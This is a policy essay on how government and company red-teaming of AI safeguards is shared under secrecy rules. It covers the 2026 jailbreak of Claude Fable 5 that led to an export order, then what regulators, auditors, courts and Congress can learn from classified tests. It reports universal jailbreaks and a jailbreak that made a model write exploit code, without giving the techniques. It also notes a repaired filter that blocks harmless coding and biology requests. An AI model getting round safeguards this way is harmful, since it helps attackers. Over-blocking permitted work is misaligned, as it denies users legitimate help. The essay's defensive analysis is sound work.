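By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a wide range of harmful requests, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

US CAISI and UK AISI also tested the filters that protect Anthropic's models, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses they found, including a universal jailbreak that exposed a general flaw in the design. Anthropic's engineers restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single technique. To do this, they had to understand why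 the technique worked, which they could hardly have learned from a list of topics.

The testers found so much partly because the companies gave them extensive access. Both companies supplied unreleased safeguards, models with protections removed, and internal documents on what the safeguards should block. Anthropic let testers see its filters' scores during testing. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

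Most of the confidential information therefore went from the companies to the governments. A developer could give the NSA the same access, but the NSA might not be able to send its findings back. Delay would also be a problem. A 30-day test has time for about four weekly rounds of testing and repair, but would have time for only two if each finding also had to wait seven days for a tear line.

These accounts come mainly from the companies, which chose what to publish. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the tests led to "concrete security improvements", but the details are in the companies' posts. Neither company reported how many weaknesses it had not repaired, and Anthropic gave no repair times. OpenAI's repair time of one business day is a poor guide to how long retraining a filter takes, because the flaws in ChatGPT Agent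 were partly conventional software flaws.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A year later, Anthropic had to respond to a finding that the government had barely described. On 9 June 2026, the company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

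The reported trigger was a jailbreak report from another company, Amazon, not a known classified test. The case therefore shows the harm from missing detail rather than from classification itself.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but what they told the officials is not public.

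At 1pm the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials that day. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less serious than one that would defeat all the safeguards.

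In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited export laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries whose military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic therefore learned from the letter whom the government feared, but not which weakness the company was supposed to fix.

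That night, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. Both models were offline by about 10pm.

### When Anthropic got the details

Anthropic had the technical details of the jailbreak by the night of 12 June at the latest, and probably before the order. It got them from Amazon's report, not from the government. In its statement that night, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was the basis for the order.

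| Information | When Anthropic had it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak and what it produced | By the night of 12 June, probably earlier | Amazon's report |
| The government's objection, in outline | Afternoon of 12 June | Phone calls |
| The foreign users the government feared | 5:21pm on 12 June | Lutnick's letter |
| The government's view of the evidence | Between 12 and 30 June; exact date not public | Meetings with officials |
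| What Anthropic had to do to end the order | Not public | Negotiations |

Anthropic's engineers could study the jailbreak, although the government had told them little more than its conclusion. They still had to guess whether they had the right report and why officials considered the jailbreak so serious.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

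This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. If a test uses easy targets, a strong model and a weak one may get the same result. Someone would have to try the jailbreak on harder targets to find out whether it gave access to more of the model's ability.

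The NSA may have done this. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the agency and felt it had "proof". The NSA's reasoning is not public. If its analysts found that the jailbreak unlocked more than Amazon had shown, Anthropic's engineers needed to know. If they only confirmed that the technique worked, the administration and Anthropic had the same facts and disagreed about how much they mattered.

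The government may also have had a reason for the order that was unrelated to the jailbreak. It suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a source quoted by Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order. If this suspicion was part of the reason, improving a filter would not have resolved it, and the engineers would have needed to know which account or organisation to investigate.

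### The government's account

Officials blamed Anthropic for the outcome. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the order. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of persuasion.

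A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), describing Anthropic's initial position as "this is not a real issue". Another official complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. A third, quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

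Administration officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him, but an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a jailbreak of Fable 5 deserved a faster response than the same jailbreak of a weaker model.

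The government's strongest point is that Anthropic already had Amazon's report. Anthropic's engineers did not need a better letter to start work on a filter, and the company could have paused access in the meantime. Anthropic later blocked the technique but still maintained that the technique exposed no unusual ability.

Ninety minutes was too short to train and test a new filter, so Anthropic could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the models. The government also had no single public position on what would count as a solution. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, which its engineers could do. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences,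 which Anthropic's engineers could not do for it.

The type of letter that Lutnick probably used may explain some of the confusion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent private letters to chip companies requiring licences for sales to particular customers in China. A chip exporter can comply with such a letter by not shipping the goods, but an AI developer that wants to restore its product also has to know what to change. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat and how to remove it.

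### The repair and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after the order. Senior staff had travelled to Washington by 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that earlier virtual meetings had covered "specific security issues". This statement is the earliest public sign that the two sides were discussing particular weaknesses after the order took effect. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Two days later, there was news of a possible deal.

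On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the negotiations as "intense, daily talks". Lutnick told the company that the talks had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

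Mythos 5, the less protected model, thus came back first. The government could approve its users one organisation at a time, so it relied less on the model's safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, so the government had to rely mostly on its safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company wrote that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic took it offline.

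If the filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic also monitors use of the model and might notice and stop someone who kept trying. The 99% figure covers the technique in the report and is not an estimate of how well the filter would handle a new one.

The repair made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about greater restrictions on coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. Anthropic's filters already blocked some requests that were probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. Even with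 the full report, the engineers could not stop the technique without also blocking more legitimate work.

It is hard to tell how much the new filter contributed to the government's decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought that highly of the old safeguards, the new filter may have mattered less than the company's promises about future cooperation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

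The 19 days are also a poor measure of how much the missing detail delayed the fix. Anthropic did not publish how long it took to train the filter, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time went to engineering and how much to negotiation. OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT Agent much faster, but it and CAISI agreed that the flaws were real and serious, whereas Anthropic and the government spent part of June disagreeing about whether there was anything serious to fix.

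### If the report had been classified

If the jailbreak had come from a classified NSA test instead, Anthropic's uncleared engineers could not have read the report, run its prompts on other models or trained a filter on its examples. The company could have asked Moussouris for an independent opinion only if she was also cleared to read the report. A cleared liaison might have told the NSA privately that the finding looked minor, but the company would have struggled to make that argument to its customers or to Congress.

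The engineers would probably have had only something like the verbal evidence of 12 June. Given a description such as "a narrow jailbreak that lets the model find software flaws", they could have searched for the weakness themselves or blocked nearly all requests on the subject. Sample cases rewritten to remove anything secret might have allowed a more precise fix. But the engineers could have fixed a different jailbreak that fitted the description and believed they had finished. Only a retest by the NSA would have shown the mistake.

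A common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks might make such descriptions more useful. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
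- how easily others could find or obtain it

An agency might be able to release these scores while keeping the jailbreak itself secret. A developer could learn from them how urgent the problem was and, in a dispute like the one in June, where the two sides disagreed. Anthropic would presumably have given Amazon's jailbreak a low score on the first criterion, and officials could have explained why they scored it higher. The engineers still would not know what to repair. Developers also have a stake in how the scale rates their own products, so the government would need a say in setting it.

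Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and let them test its fixes independently. These promises do not oblige the government to share anything in return. Anthropic offered to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators during tests, which could give its engineers some of the direct contact that helped in 2025. In a classified test, those staff would face the same limits as any cleared liaison.

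## What regulators without clearances can decide

Engineers who receive an incomplete finding can experiment on their own model, but most regulators have to work from documents, most of which developers write. Unless someone who knows is legally allowed to tell them, regulators will not learn that a classified American test found a model dangerous.

The four most important recipients without clearances are the state authorities in California and New York, the EU's AI Office, and the private auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

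| Recipient | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer supplies | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Public reports, incident reports | Write rules and seek penalties |
| EU AI Office | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | A report on each model, and documents on request | Test models, seek their restriction or withdrawal, fine developers |
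| Accord auditors | Voluntary, with hiring due by 31 December 2026 | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Report to the developer's board |

### Whether a developer may pass on a secret finding

A developer may not put a classified finding in a report to any of the four regulators. This would break the nondisclosure agreement that cleared employees sign, and could also be a crime under the Espionage Act or, for nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act. State law cannot override these federal laws, and a request from an EU regulator is not a defence in a US prosecution.

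Findings that are not classified are easier to share:

| Type of finding | State report | EU report | Accord auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | No | No | Only if the auditor has a clearance and the agency agrees |
| Controlled unclassified information | Only if the agency allows it | Only if the agency allows it, and some material is closed to foreigners | Only if the agency accepts the auditor as a recipient |
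| Summary that the agency has cleared for publication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result of the developer's own test on the same weakness | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The last row gives developers some freedom, because they can usually share the result of their own test even if a released summary prompted them to run it. Nuclear weapons data is the exception. Sharing is also risky if a cleared employee designed the test from classified details, because the result might reveal those details.

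The US government can brief a regulator directly. Executive Order 13549 (2010) set up a programme for sharing classified information with state officials, and governors can get access without a background investigation. But a governor who learned that a model was dangerous could not tell an uncleared state attorney general why. Since 2007, the EU and the United States have had an agreement to protect each other's classified information, so an American agency could in principle brief cleared staff in Brussels. Sharing nuclear weapons data would require a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

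### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

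This duty covers only assessments that developers carry out under their own published safety frameworks. A developer whose framework does not mention the NSA's benchmark could argue that it need not disclose the result. Readers of the report therefore can't rule out that the government tested a model just because no government result was published.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some of what a secret cyber test might find. It includes expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A model that made human hackers much faster could score well on the NSA's benchmark without posing a catastrophic risk under that definition.

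Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redaction.

Suppose a published report contains the note "We have removed the results of an external cyber test to comply with federal law." California's attorney general would learn that the test took place and might have reason to ask the federal government about it. But if the test's existence was also classified, the developer could leave out the note too.

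SB 53's redaction clause applies only to documents that developers publish. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. To leave a classified finding out of a summary, a developer would have to rely on a later section, under which federal law overrides SB 53. The office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", but that does not give them a federal clearance.

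SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer could therefore omit an unclassified test score from its California report if a testing agreement prohibits disclosing it, though it is unclear whether a voluntary testing agreement counts as a contract. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

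The ban on misleading statements is harder to reconcile with secrecy. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company's cleared liaison knows that a secret test found serious nuclear risks, and an uncleared colleague writes that the company has found none. The colleague believes the statement, but a court might still ask what the company as a whole knew. The liaison could suggest deleting the sentence, but the deletion might itself hint at the secret finding. It would be safer to write "our own unclassified tests found no serious nuclear risk", since this tells readers which evidence the claim rests on.

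SB 53 also prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. That protection does not release anyone from a secrecy agreement with the federal government, so a cleared liaison who wants to report a classified finding should take it to a federal official authorized to read it.

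### New York

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar rules. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also allows redactions for national security. The developer must explain them and keep the redacted text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

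The most relevant difference is who enforces the law. New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, and it has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use these powers to standardise redaction notices. If developers had to state either "federal law requires this redaction" or "we consider this redaction necessary", officials could tell which ones to question.

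Both states may lose some incident reports to the federal government. A new office in the New York department will be able to accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's Office of Emergency Services has the same power, and the federal rule it accepts need not require reports to California. If a federal agency then classified the reports it received, the state would no longer have an unclassified version of its own.

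Davis Wright Tremaine warned that federal efforts to limit state AI laws could also weaken both acts. For now, neither state needs classified federal information to penalise a developer that breaks its own published promises. SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a release, so even a full classified report would not let the state do much more than it already can.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has more power. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

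Many large developers meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it.

The EU code's exception for redactions is narrower than California's. California lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect national security, and developers make the first judgment about what that is. The EU exception applies only when a law requires the redaction. It clearly covers classified information, but it may not cover controlled unclassified information if only a testing agreement prevents disclosure, because an agreement isn't a law.

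The code also calls for samples of a model's inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the test results for themselves. A developer could supply these for its own tests but not for a classified one. If the AI Office had only a released grade, it would have to take that grade on trust.

The AI Office can avoid much of this problem by running its own tests of the model. For hacking, it could commission a test on a replica of an office network and get results that it can read, check and use in a decision. The test would probably be less realistic than one based on American intelligence, but the AI Office would know how it worked. A European test of the model's nuclear weapons knowledge would be harder. France has the necessary expertise, but the results of a French test would be classified, so the AI Office would still depend on a summary.

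### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies agreed to checks by private auditors in the Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, but Mascellino's account does not mention nuclear ones.

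Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Duball described it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

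Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells this kind of audit, so she has an interest in stricter standards. But she is right that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

Secrecy widens the gap. An auditor assessing a developer's cyber safeguards would want to know if the NSA had already broken them. But the audit firm would need a clearance to read the report, and a private promise to hire an auditor may not count as a government need that justifies one. If a firm hired on 31 December nominated an uncleared employee for a Top Secret clearance that day, an average case would finish around 31 August 2027, seven months after the board committees are due to meet.

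An auditor without access can still test the safeguards independently and say what the audit left out. Similarly, financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor could write, "We did not see the results of any classified government test," which reveals nothing secret and stops the board from reading a favourable report as approval of everything.

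Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the Accord. The Director's role in tear-line disputes makes him well placed to arrange for auditors to receive unclassified summaries, though the published milestones do not include this.

### Putting a number on what a summary loses

How much a regulator loses when an agency shortens a finding depends on the decision. A calculation based on the invented network test, which rated models high, borderline or low, shows why. Suppose a regulator has to allow a model's release or delay it, and starts with the following estimates:

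- The chance that the model is dangerous is 30%.
- Allowing a dangerous model costs 100, in any unit, and delaying a safe one costs 20. The other two outcomes cost nothing.
- A dangerous model has a 70% chance of a high rating, 20% of borderline and 10% of low.
- A safe model has a 5% chance of a high rating, 25% of borderline and 70% of low.

Without a report, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 from allowing a model and 0.7 × 20 = 14 from delaying it, so the regulator should delay every model.

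The regulator can use the rating to treat models differently. The costs below are already weighted by how often each rating occurs, so they can be added.

| Rating | How often it occurs | Chance that a model with this rating is dangerous | Cost of allowing | Cost of delaying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24.5% | 86% | 21 | 0.7 | Delay |
| Borderline | 23.5% | 26% | 6 | 3.5 | Delay |
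| Low | 52% | 6% | 3 | 9.8 | Allow |

The expected cost falls to 0.7 + 3.5 + 3 = 7.2, so the rating is worth 14 − 7.2 = 6.8. In general:

**Value of a report = min_a Σ_s p(s) C(a,s) − Σ_r min_a Σ_s p(s) P(r|s) C(a,s)**

Here *s* is the model's true state (dangerous or safe), *p(s)* is the chance of that state before the report, *a* is the action, *C(a,s)* is the resulting loss, and *P(r|s)* is the chance of report *r* in that state. The first term is the loss from the best single action applied to all models. The second is the loss when the regulator can choose the best action for each report.

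Suppose the agency considers three ratings too revealing and merges two of them. If it merges high and borderline, the expected cost stays at 7.2, because the regulator would have delayed both groups anyway.

If the agency merges the borderline and low categories, the expected loss rises to 9.7. The regulator should delay a model only if its chance of being dangerous is above 20/120, or about 17%. About 12% of the models in the merged group are dangerous, so the regulator allows them all, including the borderline models it would otherwise have delayed. The summary now reduces the expected loss by 4.3, which is 63% of the original 6.8.

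The usefulness of the "covered frontier model" label in Executive Order 14409 depends on where its threshold falls. If the threshold fell between low and borderline, a regulator in this example could make decisions as good from the label as from the full rating. If it fell between borderline and high, the label would lose 37% of the rating's value. The regulator could not tell which case applied, because the threshold is secret.

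Another regulator might need the opposite summary. If delaying a safe model meant a loss of 40 instead of 20, it would be better to allow a borderline model. Merging borderline and low would then leave the expected loss at 10.4, while merging high and borderline would raise it to 11.4. To write a useful two-level summary, an agency therefore has to know what the regulator will do with it.

### Why a summary cannot beat its source

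The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind this example in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and a second paper in 1953. A person who has the full report can always write the summary themselves and act on that. So the full report can never lead to worse decisions than the summary, as long as the reader understands both and the full report takes no extra time, effort or money to use.

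Blackwell's theorem applies to any garbling of a report, including merged ratings. One report is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding random noise, without looking again at the thing being tested. Blackwell showed that the original is at least as valuable as the garbled version for every decision, whatever the stakes and starting beliefs. He also proved the converse, so if neither of two reports is a garbling of the other, some decision-makers will do better with the first and others with the second.

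The theorem doesn't cover documents that add new information. NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs probably drew on its staff's expertise as well as the tests of Claude, so for some purposes it could be more useful than the transcripts alone. The theorem also doesn't account for timing or leaks. A summary that arrives before a decision is more useful than a full report that arrives after it, and a full report that spies can steal from a regulator may do more harm than good.

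The condition that the reader understands the report matters most for secret tests. To use the rating, the regulator needs to know how often dangerous and safe models get each result, and an agency may classify that information. Suppose the test is much weaker than the regulator thinks. A dangerous model gets high, borderline and low ratings 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, while a safe one gets them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A regulator that still delays high and borderline models and allows low ones has an expected loss of 16, compared with 14 if it had no report. A sentence on the test's reliability may therefore help a regulator more than a more detailed score would.

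### How much an affected developer must hear

Uncleared regulators have no general legal right to classified American information. A developer may have a limited right to an explanation if officials use a classified finding against it. The leading American case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014).

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, some of them near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the government had taken the company's property without due process, because Ralls had not seen any of the evidence or been given a chance to answer it. The court held that an affected company must receive notice of the official action, access to the unclassified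 evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. It did not require the government to disclose anything classified. The two sides later settled.

If officials banned a model based on the invented network test, this rule would entitle the developer to the unclassified parts of the report. The agency's classification guide would determine what those were. The developer might get the model's score, the starting conditions and the main weaknesses if the guide classified only the transcripts, but little more than notice of the ban under *Ralls* if everything was classified.

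In later cases, American courts have not set a firm minimum for what must remain after officials remove the secrets. In *Fares v. Smith* (2018), the same court accepted unclassified summaries of sensitive evidence in a challenge to financial sanctions. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on the public record alone to uphold a law requiring the app's sale or closure, and declined to consider classified evidence that the government had filed. Courts can avoid the question of secret evidence if the public evidence is enough to support the government's action.

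A developer also has to show that the government took something the Constitution protects. Ralls could show this because it already owned its wind farms. An export order is harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, though the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. Because the order applied inside the United States, Anthropic might have had a better argument than an ordinary exporter has.

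British law can set a higher minimum. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see the secret evidence and argue for a suspect, but generally could not discuss it with him afterwards. The court held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. The hearing was unfair if the suspect was told only general assertions and the secret evidence was decisive, however strong that evidence was.

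Under this rule, the government may have to choose between disclosing the core of its case and giving up the evidence. After an AI test, telling the developer only that "your model is dangerous" would almost certainly be too vague. "Your model took over most of a test network after starting with an employee's login" would give the developer something to answer and still protect the transcripts.

British courts do not require this minimum disclosure in every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him when it withdrew his security clearance. The Supreme Court decided that he had no automatic right to the minimum, since his liberty was not at stake. But in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2010), the Court of Appeal had applied it to a company, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from the British financial market.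 An order shutting a developer out of the British market would resemble *Bank Mellat* more than *Tariq*, though no court has decided such a case.

The EU's courts would put similar pressure on the AI Office. In its second *Kadi* judgment (2013), which concerned sanctions on a Saudi businessman, the EU's Court of Justice required the authorities to support at least one of their stated reasons with evidence or information that the court could examine. If the AI Office fined a developer because of a classified American test, it would need the US government's permission to show the judges that evidence. It would have a stronger case if it had repeated the test itself.

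## Briefings to legislators

Members of Congress can read classified findings without a clearance because of the office they hold, so an agency could brief a senator on a classified AI test the day it ends. Their aides do need clearances, so the aide who drafts a member's AI bill may be unable to hear about the test that prompted it.

### How members hear secrets

The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) explains that the rules vary between the two chambers and among offices. Before House members can receive classified information, they must swear not to disclose it. Senators take no such general oath, but the Senate can expel a member who reveals its confidential business.

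Briefings take place in secure rooms. Members leave their phones outside and leave any notes they take in the room. On 28 April 2026, for example, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) met its witnesses in a secure room before questioning them in an open hearing. The witnesses included General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

The House and Senate intelligence committees receive more classified information than other committees. Under the National Security Act of 1947, as later amended, agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and provide related material on request. Both committees have secure offices and cleared staff, as do the armed services committees, which oversee NNSA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. House members outside the intelligence committee need its permission to read its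 classified files.

Other members get less help from aides. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed one personal aide with access to the most sensitive intelligence. Personal aides in the House can obtain Top Secret clearances, but the House has generally not let them see that kind of intelligence.

Legislators briefed without their staff may be unable to judge what they hear. In July 2003, the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. Similarly, a senator told that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks may not know to ask, as an experienced aide would, whether the model started with a login.

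Members may not repeat classified information to uncleared colleagues, companies or voters. But the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from prosecution for what they say during legislative work. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it in court. Only a member's own chamber can punish such a disclosure, though an agency may then share less with that member.

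### Committees that write AI law

The Senate Intelligence Committee must include members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. The House has a similar rule. Neither chamber reserves a seat for the committees most likely to write general AI law, such as Commerce in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House.

Another example is the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, the powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The day before, the committee held an open hearing on AI with four witnesses from an industry association and three research organisations (Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already complained in a letter on its website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that members also needed to hear from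 administration officials. Officials could not have discussed secret scores in an open hearing, but they could have explained who decides whether a model is too dangerous.

These committees can request their own closed briefings, and sometimes the whole Senate gets one, as in July 2023, when it held its first classified briefing on AI for all senators. But a single briefing does not help much with drafting a bill, which takes months and involves many aides, lawyers and outside experts. The bill also cannot refer to a secret finding, because bills are public.

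Legislators who have not seen the evidence can still write useful rules about procedure. They could give developers a right to reply, set a deadline for telling developers about weaknesses, or require an independent check of the tests. They would find it much harder to decide how capable a model must be before the government should test it. If they leave that threshold to the NSA, they give up some control over how many companies the law affects.

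### The British committee

Britain gives regular access to a much smaller group. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has nine members from the two Houses, whom Parliament appoints from the Prime Minister's nominees. They can see secrets without being vetted, but the Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose intelligence without permission.

The committee reports to Parliament after removing anything that the Prime Minister considers harmful to the intelligence agencies' work. It marks removed text with asterisks, so readers can see where the gaps are. Publication can be slow. The committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister in October 2019, but the public did not get it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in forming a new committee.

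The British committee can question GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, about AI. Its authority over UK AISI is less clear, because the institute belongs to a science department that the government created in 2023, about a decade after Parliament passed the law the committee now operates under.

### How one finding changed as people repeated it

In 2026, the NSA's director, Rudd, told Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret test result, which Warner then made public. In the test, US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, using its model Mythos. The work was part of Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic launched in April to give selected organisations early access to the model.

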